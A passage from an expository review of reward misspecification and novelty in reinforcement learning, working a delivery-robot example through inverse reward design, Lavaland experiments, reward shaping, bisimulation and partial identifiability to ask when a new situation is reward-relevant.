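| Reward | New sizes for rewards and penalties | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

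Moving obstacles were the easiest change for DQN and the hardest for the other two algorithms, so a test of one component is a poor guide to the rest. Results varied widely between runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation.

The reward change comes closest to the delivery robot's problem, but it alters only the reward signal. The penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1, the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, and the reward for reaching the target fell from 10 to 1. A collision was therefore as bad as 100,000 moves before the shift and as bad as ten after it. The researchers measured success rate throughout, so their standard for a good run stayed the same while the agent's instructions changed. The delivery robot's designer has the opposite problem, because her written reward stays the same while the world starts to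 contain things she has unwritten preferences about.

The five components don't separate those things either. Wibowo and colleagues count a scene's fixed appearance and layout as part of the starting state, so lava, wet dirt, gold and seedlings that are there when the robot sets out all belong to the same component.

### Whose loss?

Regret comes closer than class labels to what the designer cares about, but it needs a loss function that already covers the novelty. CartPole has one because its rules define when the pole has fallen. For handwriting, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues compute world regret from correct transcriptions. Farid and colleagues assume a robot can measure its loss after each attempt, for instance by checking whether the gripper holds the mug. Balloch and colleagues assume the agent's mission stays the same and leave changes of goal to future work. In each case, someone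 had specified the task's aim completely enough to score any outcome.

Boult and colleagues acknowledge that only an oracle with access to the ground truth can compute regret in world space. An agent can approximate regret from its observations, but its estimate may be wrong even when it has the right answer, because the best decision on limited information can still turn out badly. They also say that the risk of an unknown item cannot be known until the item itself is known, so regret is a score given after the fact. An experimenter who knows the answers can use it to sort novelties, but an agent that has just met something new needs the score before it acts.

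The delivery robot's only loss function is the negative of the designed reward. The route through lava earns 0.7 more of that reward than the route over dirt, so the robot has zero regret if it drives into the lava and a regret of 0.7 if it goes round. Crushing the seedlings adds no regret, because the designed reward scores them as grass. To sort these novelties as the designer would, the robot first has to infer a loss that reflects what she wants, and its main evidence is the reward she wrote down.

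## What does a designed reward say about a situation its designer never considered?

A designer who gives the delivery robot +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass has told it nothing about lava. The numbers are still some evidence of what she wants, because she chose them after seeing how they made a robot behave. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the robot uses the designed reward and the environment she designed it for to infer which intended rewards could have led her to choose those numbers.

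### Working back from the numbers

The method's one assumption about designers is that they tend to write rewards that produce the behaviour they want in the training environment. This assumption doesn't cover other environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In the same way, the robot considers which other rewards the designer could have written. Inverse reward design infers a reward from one that a person wrote, while the older method of inverse reinforcement learning infers it from watching a person act. *Mavrl* (2026) similarly treats several kinds of feedback at once as noisy observations of one hidden reward function.

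Write w̃ for the weights of the designed reward, w* for the weights of the intended reward and M for the training environment. A robot that follows w̃ in M takes some route, and φ̃ lists that route's features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground (or the average numbers, if its routes vary). The designer's true reward for this behaviour is w*·φ̃, which is each count times its intended weight, added up. The observation model gives the probability that she writes w̃:

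P(w̃ | w*, M) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number β describes how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best one available. Bayes' rule then reverses the model:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w*) is the prior, the robot's belief about the intended reward before it considers the designed reward, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its belief after doing so.

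Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over three cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass, and the robot has ten steps. The designer chooses between two rewards that differ only in the weight for grass, −0.2 or −0.5. The robot crosses the grass if the weight is −0.2 and stays on the dirt if it is −0.5. She chooses −0.2. The robot initially treats both weights as equally likely to be her true weight, and assumes that β = 5.

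| True weight of grass | True reward, grass route | True reward, dirt route | Chance that she writes −0.2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 82% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 18% | 18% |

The robot now treats the number she wrote as probably right, but assigns an 18% chance that she made a mistake and minds grass more than the number implies.

### Why lava keeps its prior

Suppose the robot also considers lava. Its prior gives the intended weight of lava a one-third chance each of being −10, 0 or +1, whatever the weight of grass. The training map has no lava, so lava adds zero to the true reward of both routes under all three weights. The chance that the designer writes −0.2 is therefore still 82% or 18%, depending only on the weight of grass. After seeing the designed reward, the robot still gives each lava weight a one-third chance.

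The same holds for any feature that is absent from training. Split the intended weights into w_old, for features that occur in M, and w_new, for features that do not. Every route in M has a count of zero for the new features, so w_new drops out of the exponential and out of every term in Z. This leaves

P(w_old, w_new | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w_old, M) × P(w_old) × P(w_new | w_old).

If the two groups of weights are independent under the prior, the last factor is P(w_new), so the posterior for the new weights equals their prior.

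A single training map with lava would have changed this. Suppose two cells of lava had replaced the grass, and the designer had chosen a reward that kept the robot on the dirt rather than one that sent it through the lava. With β = 5, a designer whose true weight for lava was 0 would make that choice only 3% of the time, and one who liked lava would almost never make it. The probability the robot assigns to a true lava weight of −10 would rise from one third to 97%.

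Under this model, the robot also ignores a penalty that the designer never tested. Suppose she wrote −10 for lava as a precaution, though her training map had none. A reward with −10 for lava and one with 0 produce the same behaviour on that map, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that the robot should treat two such rewards as equally likely, whichever one she wrote. This keeps the robot from relying on a 0 that she left in by default, but it also discards the information in a −10 that she chose deliberately.

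A designed reward can give almost no information about the designer's preference on a feature, even if that feature occurred in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) describes a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, and the program picks a $7 nonstop flight. The $6 flight was also overnight, but the penalty for stops was enough to rule it out, so she adds no penalty for overnight flights, and the program buys a cheap one on its next search.

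Under the observation model, the program could have learned little about Alice's penalty for overnight flights from her reward. The calculation assumes only those two flights, β = 1 per dollar, and a true penalty that is equally likely to be $0 or $3. If it is $0, the $6 flight is worse for her by $4 overall, and 98.2% of the time she writes a reward that picks the $7 flight. If it is $3, she does so 99.9% of the time. Seeing such a reward raises the program's belief in the $3 penalty only from 50% to 50.4%. Mindermann and colleagues remark that a person who knew only that Alice dislikes layovers would struggle too.

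### Planning for the worst case

Given a posterior, a robot usually chooses the route with the highest expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the average of the candidate weights, which ignores how uncertain they are. Lead author Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that a robot planning this way assumes that whatever the designer forgot is worth its prior average. He said the lava might, for all the robot can tell, be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold.

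If the prior gives lava equal odds of −10, 0 and +10, the average is 0. The two-cell route over lava has an expected reward of 8.0, and the robot drives into the lava, just as it would with the designed reward. With equal odds of −10, 0 and +1, the average is −3, and the robot stays on the dirt, but only because this prior is pessimistic.

The 2017 paper therefore uses worst-case planning. The robot draws a set of weights from the posterior, finds each route's lowest total under any of them, and takes the route whose lowest total is highest:

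best route = argmax over routes ξ of (min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of route ξ. The table applies this to two maps. On the first, the robot can cross two cells of lava or three of dry dirt. On the second, rain has soaked the three-cell path, and the only alternative is five cells of dry ground. Wet dirt is a feature of its own here, absent from training, and it has the same prior as lava.

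| Map | Route | If the new weight is −10 | If it is 0 | If it is +1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Two cells of lava | −12 | 8 | 10 | −12 |
| Lava | Three cells of dry dirt | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Rain | Three cells of wet dirt | −23 | 7 | 10 | −23 |
| Rain | Five cells of dry dirt | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The robot avoids the new ground both times. The designer would be glad of the first detour, but the second lowers her true reward by 1.8, because she values wet dirt as much as dry dirt.

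Changing the rule for caution doesn't help tell lava from wet dirt. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tries two rules. One uses the worst-case reward in each cell, and the other uses the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. Lava and wet dirt have the same three possible weights, so they have the same worst case, average and variance, and any rule that uses only these numbers treats them alike.

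### What could separate lava from wet dirt

The inference marks both features as unknown, so the difference has to come from the prior or from the choice of features. A more informative prior could link the weight of wet dirt to the weight of dry dirt, so that what the robot learned about dirt in training would carry over to wet dirt. If the robot believed that the two weights differ by at most 0.1, the wet path would be worth between 7.0 and 7.6, and the robot would drive on. But whoever wrote this prior would already have decided that rain hardly matters.

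The features can also determine whether something counts as new. If a single feature responds to both wet and dry dirt, then wet dirt isn't new and earns 0.1 per cell with no uncertainty. But a single feature for grass also responds to the seedlings, so the robot assigns them −0.2 per cell, again with no uncertainty, and may drive over them. The list of features has the same role as a classifier's list of labels, and someone has to choose it too.

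Raw measurements make the comparison closer. In the earlier example from Long and colleagues, the robot measured the greenness and temperature of the ground, and all its training ground was at 15 °C. Every ten-step route in training therefore has the same total temperature, 150. A weight on temperature changes the true reward of every route by the same amount, which cancels between the exponential and Z, so the posterior for this weight also equals its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same constant to a feature on every route leaves the posterior unchanged.

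When the training data give no evidence about whether temperature matters, a linear classifier learns to ignore it, while a robot that uses inverse reward design becomes cautious about hot ground because it plans for the worst case.

Suppose the prior gives equal odds to a weight of −0.01, 0 or +0.01 for each degree above 15 °C. Lava at 700 °C under a dark crust has about the same greenness as dirt, so crossing two cells of it gives a reward of 8.2 before temperature is counted. The worst case is 8.2 − 2 × 685 × 0.01 = −5.5, so the robot keeps to the dirt. Crossing three cells of wet dirt at 12 °C has a worst case of 7.3 − 3 × 3 × 0.01 = 7.21, which is better than the detour, so the robot crosses them.

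This time the robot gets both right, because lava is much further from the training data than wet dirt is. In effect it ranks new ground by distance from that data, as many OOD detectors do, so it will make the same kind of mistakes. If a steam pipe heated the path to 100 °C without harming the robot, the worst case would be 7.3 − 3 × 85 × 0.01 = 4.75, and the robot would take the five-cell detour unnecessarily. Seedlings as warm and as green as grass would cause no uncertainty.

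### The fallback has to come from somewhere

Worst-case planning has a technical problem that matters for design. If a robot always takes ten steps, adding −3 to the reward of every cell lowers every route's total by 30 and leaves the robot's behaviour the same. We therefore can't infer such a constant from the designed reward, and each set of weights drawn from the posterior may contain a different one by accident.

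Suppose one sample for the lava map gives lava a weight of −10, so the lava route is worth −12 and the dirt route 7.3. Another gives lava a weight of +1 but happens to include the constant −30, so the lava route is worth −20 and the dirt route −22.7. The worst case across the two samples is −20 for lava and −22.7 for dirt, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and that it took him a long time to find this cause.

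The remedy is to measure every sample from a common reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the route the robot would have taken in training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour that resembles training. The third compares each route with the others available on the map. The second worked best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps to contain a familiar kind of route.

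What the robot does when it is unsure depends on the choice of reference point, which the inference can't supply. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that "you have to say what to do in that case". For example, staying put suits a robot on a path better than a drone in the air.

His case for caution also rests on knowledge from outside the model. He described risk aversion as a shortcut for a prior that includes rare disasters, and said that his team had used a bell-shaped prior out of laziness. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a prior with more extreme values in both directions wouldn't justify caution, since unexpected windfalls would balance the disasters. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extremes have to be mostly bad.

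### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot moves up, down, left or right over target, dirt, grass and lava. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Their test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and neighbouring cells tended to be the same kind. They compared the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava when it used inverse reward design and when it took the designed reward literally.

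Computing Z exactly is impractical, because there are infinitely many rewards the designer could have written and each requires solving a separate planning problem. The team tried two approximations. The first sums the exponential over a random sample of rewards. The second borrows a formula from inverse reinforcement learning. It can be interpreted as the robot working out how it would have behaved in training, pretending that the designer showed it that behaviour β times, and inferring a reward from these imaginary demonstrations.

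They also tested two versions of the worst case, in which the robot picks the worst sample either once for the whole route, as in the formula above, or separately at each step. Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and wet dirt +1, and another gives lava +1 and wet dirt −10. A route over one cell of each has a worst case of −9 if the robot picks one sample for the whole route, but −20 if it picks one at each step. The step-by-step version was much more reliable. The team suggests this is because the robot has only a limited set of samples. The step-by-step version works if, for each kind of ground, some sample gives it a low reward, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that gives low rewards to all of them.

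In the two easier tests, the robot had a ready-made feature for each kind of ground. The first test introduced lava that the designed reward didn't penalise, and inverse reward design led the robot to avoid it.

The second test gave the robot two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), specifies that the designed reward uses only the sensor that registered lava as the target. While the sensors agree, no behaviour can show how much weight the designer would put on each, so a reward based on the other sensor is as likely as the one she wrote.

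If the deceptive cell is two cells of dirt away and the real target is three, a robot that takes the designed reward literally expects a total reward of 8.2 from going to the deceptive cell and 7.3 from going to the target, so it goes to the deceptive cell, which is lava. A robot using inverse reward design considers that the deceptive cell might be worth either +1 or −0.2 per step. In the worst case, going there earns 0.2 − 8 × 0.2 = −1.4, so the robot goes to the real target, on which both sensors agree.

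Each reading was familiar in this test and only their combination was new, so checking each sensor separately would not have detected anything. The method doesn't account for why the sensors disagree. If the second sensor broke and reported grass at the real target, the same calculation would keep the robot away from that target.

The two harder tests took away the ready-made features. Each cell produced a reading of 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the kind of ground, and nothing in the reading was labelled as lava. The designer wanted the same rewards as before for target, dirt and grass, and forgot that lava might exist. She could turn this into a reward in two ways:

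| Type of designed reward | How the designer builds it |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | She takes 1,000 sample readings of dirt, grass and target, and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers |
| Classifier features | She trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and gives each label its reward |

The results with raw observations were much like those of the easier tests. Some of the linear formulas that fit the training maps give lava readings a low reward, and these formulas are as likely as the one the designer used, so the robot avoided lava.

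Classifying the ground first made every method do much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier must give lava one of its three labels, and sometimes that label is "target". If one lava cell in ten were mislabelled this way, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 41% of the time. Inverse reward design did worse because it searches for rewards that are linear in the 50 numbers, while the behaviour it has to match came from a classifier whose labels are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot therefore has to find a linear reward that roughly matches the behaviour as well as work out how uncertain that reward is, and finding the reward is much easier when the designed reward is itself linear.

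The experiments show that the method can make a robot avoid something its designer forgot to penalise, but not that it can tell which new things matter, because lava was the only new terrain and it was always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their measure because they thought a conservative robot should avoid a kind of cell it has never seen, which counts all novelty as harmful. A robot that refused to move would also have scored perfectly. The team picked its planning method by comparing the options in Lavaland, so the results may slightly overstate how well that method works.

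### When the intended reward is not among the candidates

A cautious robot also misses the pot of gold. Raising the best value in the prior from +1 to +1,000 would make no difference, because worst-case planning depends only on the lowest value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

A more basic limit is that the robot can only consider rewards in its hypothesis space, the set of rewards with some probability under its prior. In their experiments, every candidate reward was a linear function of the features. The team warns that linear rewards would fail if the robot's only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each kind of ground.

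Lavaland's own colours can illustrate this. In the paper's pictures the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure yellow is (1, 1, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and red is (1, 0, 0). Suppose the training maps also contain black tarmac, (0, 0, 0), which the designer values at 0. Yellow plus black equals red plus green, so any linear reward must obey

reward(red) = reward(yellow) + reward(black) − reward(green) = 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

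Once training has fixed the other three values, every remaining candidate makes lava better than the target. The samples all agree, so the worst case is also 1.2 per step, and the cautious robot heads for the lava and stays there. Its caution depends on disagreement between the candidates, and the choice of features has removed that disagreement.

On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described a similar effect in a model where a robot learns from a person's orders. Superfluous features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out, but a robot that lacked features the person cared about could end up "confidently wrong". In inverse reward design, superfluous features can cause problems too, because the robot never rules out a feature that is absent from training and so avoids anything that has it.

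The model of the designer is also simple. It treats her mistakes as random, though a real designer may repeat the same kind of mistake. It also takes the training environment as given, although Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that people usually choose that environment to show what they think is important. On that view, an absence from the training map can be a clue. The delivery robot's designer might have left out wet dirt because she thought rain made no difference, and lava because it never crossed her mind, but the robot can't tell from the map why either is missing.

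## Can "reward-relevant" be defined when the intent is unstated?

The working definition of reward-relevant novelty depends on the behaviour a designer would want, but the delivery robot's designer never said what she wants it to do about lava or seedlings. Detection researchers face a milder form of this problem and solve it with a list of labels. A definition based on reward needs a substitute for that list.

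### Matching the two vocabularies

Each of the main terms in detection has a counterpart in reward design, but every match has a gap.

| In detection | In reward design | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Features to which the designer gave a weight | A weight of zero may be a judgement or an oversight |
| Training images | Environments in which she tried out the reward | She may have tried only one |
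| Correct label | Behaviour she would want | For new situations, no record of it exists |
| New class | Lava, gold, seedlings: the wanted behaviour changes | An existing weight may cover the new thing by accident, as with the seedlings |
| Covariate-shifted ID | Wet dirt: the look changes, the wanted behaviour doesn't | The robot can't confirm this without knowing what she wants |
| Near-OOD | Seedlings: relevant, but very like grass | Resemblance has no bearing on cost |
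| Far-OOD | Lava and gold: relevant, and unlike anything in training | One is bad and the other good |
| Declining to answer | Stopping, or falling back on a familiar route | Stopping is also an action, and may be costly |

Covariate shift applies best here. If we replace the unchanged label with an unchanged wanted action, wet dirt is an exact example, because the ground is new and the robot should still drive on. But a benchmark comes with labels for its blurred dogs, and the robot has no such label for wet dirt.

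Four definitions try to do without the missing record or to reconstruct it. The table applies them to the four test cases.

| Definition | A novelty is relevant if | Lava | Wet dirt | Gold | Seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | it changes the behaviour she would want | Relevant | Harmless | Relevant | Relevant |
| Changed value | it changes the total the robot can earn from the designed reward | Relevant | Harmless, if the robot reads it as dirt | Harmless (wrong) | Harmless (wrong) |
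| Untested | it did not occur where she tried out the reward | Relevant | Relevant (wrong) | Relevant | Relevant, but the robot can't tell |
| Disagreement | rewards that fit her evidence favour different actions | Relevant | Relevant (wrong), unless the robot links it to dry dirt | Relevant, if some candidate reward values it enough | Harmless (wrong) |
| Revision | she would change the reward once told of it | Relevant | Harmless | Relevant | Relevant |

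### Values and choices

The changed-value definition needs only the designed reward. If lava replaces the grass on the short cut, the robot's maximum reward rises from 7.6 to 8.0, so lava counts as relevant. Wet dirt counts as harmless if the robot recognises it as dirt, but as relevant if the robot treats it as a new kind of ground with a weight of zero, because a three-cell path then earns 7.0 instead of 7.3. Gold and seedlings don't change the maximum reward, because the designed reward gives nothing for gold and scores seedlings as grass.

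This definition also has a problem that has nothing to do with novelty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent. They proved that one kind of addition never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward R with

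R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the potentials of the states along a route cancel, leaving only the last minus the first. If the start has a potential of −4 and the target a potential of 0, every route that ends on the target gains 4. The dirt route goes from 7.3 to 11.3 and the grass route from 7.6 to 11.6, so the grass route still wins by 0.3.

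Additions that don't come from a potential can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step towards the target and no penalty for steps away. A robot on the target can then step off onto dirt and back on, which earns 0.1 + 1 + 2 = 3.1, while staying for the same two steps earns 2. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such additions. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only changes to the reward guaranteed to keep the best policies are adding a term that comes from a potential and multiplying by a positive number.

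A designer can therefore change every value without changing what the robot should do, so relevance has to be defined in terms of choices. But counting a novelty as relevant only if it changes which route earns the most designed reward would leave out lava, because the robot takes the same two-cell short cut whether it is grass or lava.

Both versions treat the designed reward as the definitive statement of what the designer wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) remark in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that getting a reward function directly from a person leaves no ambiguity, but that people try to learn rewards from other evidence because reward functions are hard to write.

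### Harmless differences under a known reward

For a known reward, researchers can say exactly which differences are harmless. They do this in order to treat several states as one, which leaves an agent with less to learn. The strictest standard is bisimulation. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C of bisimilar states.

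According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states are bisimilar only if each action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Wet and dry dirt are bisimilar if the designer values them equally and the robot drives over them in the same way. If rain lowers a move's chance of success from 99% to 97%, wet and dry dirt are no longer bisimilar, although the best move is almost certainly the same on both.

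In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list five standards for merging states, drawn from their 2006 work on a unified theory of abstraction. Under all but the loosest standard, an agent that plans with the merged states is guaranteed to find a policy that is optimal in the original environment.

| Two states may merge if they share | Is planning with merged states still optimal? |
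|---|---|
| Rewards and next-state probabilities (bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| A best action and its value | Yes |
| A best action | Not always |

The loosest standard is the closest to the working definition of harmless novelty, which also asks only that the wanted behaviour stay the same. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call it policy irrelevance. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A variable Y, such as wetness, is irrelevant at s if a single action a satisfies

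Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′)

for every other action a′ and every state s′ that differs from s only in Y.

Jong and Stone looked for irrelevant variables in a simulated task where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to one of four places. They ran a learning algorithm 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and used a statistical test to find the variables that never changed the best action. While the passenger was waiting, the destination was irrelevant at every position of the taxi. Once the passenger was inside, the destination mattered everywhere except at four squares, where driving north was right for any destination. Relevance therefore depends on the agent's current task as well as on the variable.

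Their paper also shows that sharing a best action isn't enough to make two states interchangeable, because the difference between them can still affect earlier choices. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two gates. The left gate gives a reward of 1 and leads to a yard where going forward gives another 1. The right gate gives no reward and leads to a yard where going forward gives 3. Forward is the best move in both yards, so the difference between them is policy-irrelevant. But a robot that treats the yards as one place will value them equally and take the left gate, for a total reward of 2 instead of 3.

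All five standards take the reward as given. Seedlings and grass differ under the reward the designer intended but are bisimilar under the reward the designer wrote, so a robot that compresses its states by the written reward would discard the distinction it needs. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which learns to ignore visual distractions by dropping whatever doesn't influence the reward. Information that is useless for one task may be essential for another, so the agent has to relearn its representation when the reward changes.

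A designed reward that is zero in most states makes this worse. According to *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), the usual graded version of bisimulation, which measures how far apart two states are, collapses when rewards are this sparse. States that earn nothing have no differences in reward to measure, so the distances between them shrink to zero. The paper uses the uncertainty of a learned reward predictor to keep states apart. This preserves distinctions that a later reward might need, but it can't show which ones the designer cares about.

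Testing in more environments helps but can still miss relevant features. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related tasks, keeping every feature that mattered in at least one of them, and ignoring the rest in new tasks. This is guaranteed to be safe only with a large sample. They warn that if the sample is small or the new task is rare, the agent may lack a feature it needs. For example, a robot whose test maps were all at 15 °C would ignore temperature even in a new task where it mattered.

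### Situations nobody tested

The "untested" definition counts a novelty as relevant if it did not occur in the designer's tests. It needs a record of those tests and a rule for deciding when two situations are the same. Without that rule, every situation counts as untested, since no two days have exactly the same light. If the rule ignores differences in light but not in wetness, whoever wrote it has already decided that light is harmless and wetness may not be.

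Any rule that counts wetness will wrongly classify wet dirt as relevant. The seedlings are also untested, so they are rightly classified as relevant, but applying the rule correctly requires knowing that they aren't grass. The definition also misses preferences that the tests involved but did not reveal, such as Alice's dislike of overnight flights in the flight-booking example.

### When candidate rewards disagree

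The disagreement definition starts from the rewards that fit the designer's evidence and looks for situations where they favour different actions. Skalse and colleagues supply the general principle. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what we want to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The data may be unable to separate two rewards, and this does no harm as long as both lead to the same decision.

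Skalse and colleagues then work out what unlimited data would leave open. One of their cases is an expert who usually, but not always, picks the better action. Even endless demonstrations by such a person fix the reward only up to three kinds of change:

- additions that come from a potential, as in reward shaping
- shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action that leave its average the same
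- any change at all to the reward for moves that the expert could never make in that environment

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also concludes that expert behaviour leaves the potentials undetermined "regardless of how rich the data is". This ambiguity is harmless in every environment, because shaping never changes the best policy. Rewards for impossible moves are also undetermined, but that is harmless only while the moves stay impossible. Lava is an example, because it kept its prior in the earlier calculation when the training map had none. In a fixed environment, most kinds of evidence that Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find the best policy, so learned rewards can work very well until something new appears.

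Shifting reward between a move's outcomes causes a less obvious problem. Suppose that from one cell, a move towards the target succeeds half the time and otherwise slides onto grass. Reward A gives 1 for arriving and −0.2 for sliding. Reward B gives −5 for arriving and 5.8 for sliding. The move's expected reward is 0.4 under both, so an expert who maximises expected reward behaves the same under either. If rain then raises the chance of sliding to 90%, the move's expected reward is −0.08 under A and 4.72 under B.

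Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the odds change. For any value we choose, some reward fits all the old data and gives the move that value under the new odds. This holds only if rewards can depend on where a move ends, not just on the current state and action. The delivery robot is also fairly safe, because it gives all grass the same weight and its other trips across grass would rule out B.

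Learned rewards have the same weakness as hand-written ones. *GIFT* (2026) warns that they may give "arbitrary or misleading values" to states outside the training data, and proposes grounding them in the person's high-level intent instead of in correlations from training. If the designer stated that parcels should be delivered without damaging anything, that would rule out some candidate rewards, probably including those that reward entering lava.

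Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, quantify the disagreement between candidate rewards. They define a route's loss under a candidate as the total reward of that candidate's best route minus the total reward of the route taken, both measured under that candidate. The robot takes the route whose largest loss under any candidate is smallest. They call that largest loss the uninformativeness of the evidence, and it is zero if one route is best under every candidate. The table uses the earlier maps and the earlier candidate weights of −10, 0 and +1 for the new ground.

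| Map | Route | Loss if the weight is −10 | If it is 0 | If it is +1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Two cells of lava | 19.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 |
| Lava | Three cells of dry dirt | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rain | Three cells of wet dirt | 28.5 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Rain | Five cells of dry dirt | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The robot avoids the new ground both times. The uninformativeness is 2.7 for lava and 4.5 for wet dirt, so wet dirt is more relevant by this measure. Although the robot knows equally little about both, wet dirt scores higher because the only way around it is longer. If the robot believed that wet and dry dirt differ by at most 0.1 per cell, the wet path would be best under every candidate and the uninformativeness for wet dirt would fall to zero.

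In worst-case planning, a stray constant in one sampled reward could send the robot into the lava. Measuring losses avoids this because the constant changes the values of the best route and the chosen route equally, so it cancels. Differences in scale still affect the choice. If the candidate reward that favors lava had all its weights multiplied by ten, keeping to the dirt could lose 27, more than 19.3, and the robot would choose the lava. Lazzati and Metelli limit this problem by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1 per step.

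The rule also responds to possible gains, which worst-case planning ignores. Suppose the pot of gold lies one cell off the dirt path. Fetching it takes two extra steps, so the trip earns 5.5 plus the value of the gold, compared with 7.3 for driving past. If every candidate assigns the gold a value of 1 or less, driving past is best under all of them, and the uninformativeness is zero. If one candidate assigns it a value of 1,000, the robot fetches it, but the same rule sends the robot into the lava if a candidate assigns lava a value of 1,000.

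The candidates can also disagree about familiar things. In the earlier calculation, the robot gave 82% probability to a weight of −0.2 for grass and 18% to −0.5. These two weights lead to different routes on the training map, so familiar grass counts as relevant. The seedlings produce exactly as much disagreement as any other grass, because every candidate scores them as grass.

The robot can't discover by looking around that its candidate reward functions are all wrong. Prijatelj and colleagues describe a learner that realises its hypotheses are inadequate when observations contradict every one of them. But a reward function doesn't predict what the ground will look like, so seeing lava contradicts none of the candidates. Only evidence about what the designer wants, such as her reaction, could contradict them.

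### What the designer would revise

The revision definition classifies all four cases correctly. The designer would add a penalty if told about lava but leave the reward unchanged if told about wet dirt. She would add a term for gold and a penalty for seedlings, though the robot could not apply the seedling penalty until someone gave it a way to recognise them.

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) makes a similar case for asking people. It describes a household robot that crashes after being asked to fetch a mug because something in the scene has changed since training. Whether the change is relevant to the task depends on the user, and the paper says this is "impossible a priori" to know.

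The definition requires an informed designer, and her answer depends on what she is told. She would dismiss "wet ground" but not "wet ground above a cracked pipe". Somebody also has to notice the novelty before telling her about it, and a robot that mistakes seedlings for grass won't report them. Other people may need to be asked too, because the designer might see no reason to revise anything if the seedlings belong to a neighbour. Skalse and colleagues call it a normative question whose rewards a system should learn, and say that designers should consider everyone affected.

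The revision definition also excludes some novelties that the working definition counts as reward-relevant. If a fallen tree blocks the short cut, the designer wants the robot to go round, so the tree is reward-relevant under the working definition. But she wouldn't revise the reward, because the robot can't reach the target through the tree and the designed reward already sends it round. Most new obstacles are like this. A warning is useful only for novelties that the designed reward handles badly, so "changes the wanted behaviour" is too broad a test for when to warn.

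### Relevance and uncertainty about relevance

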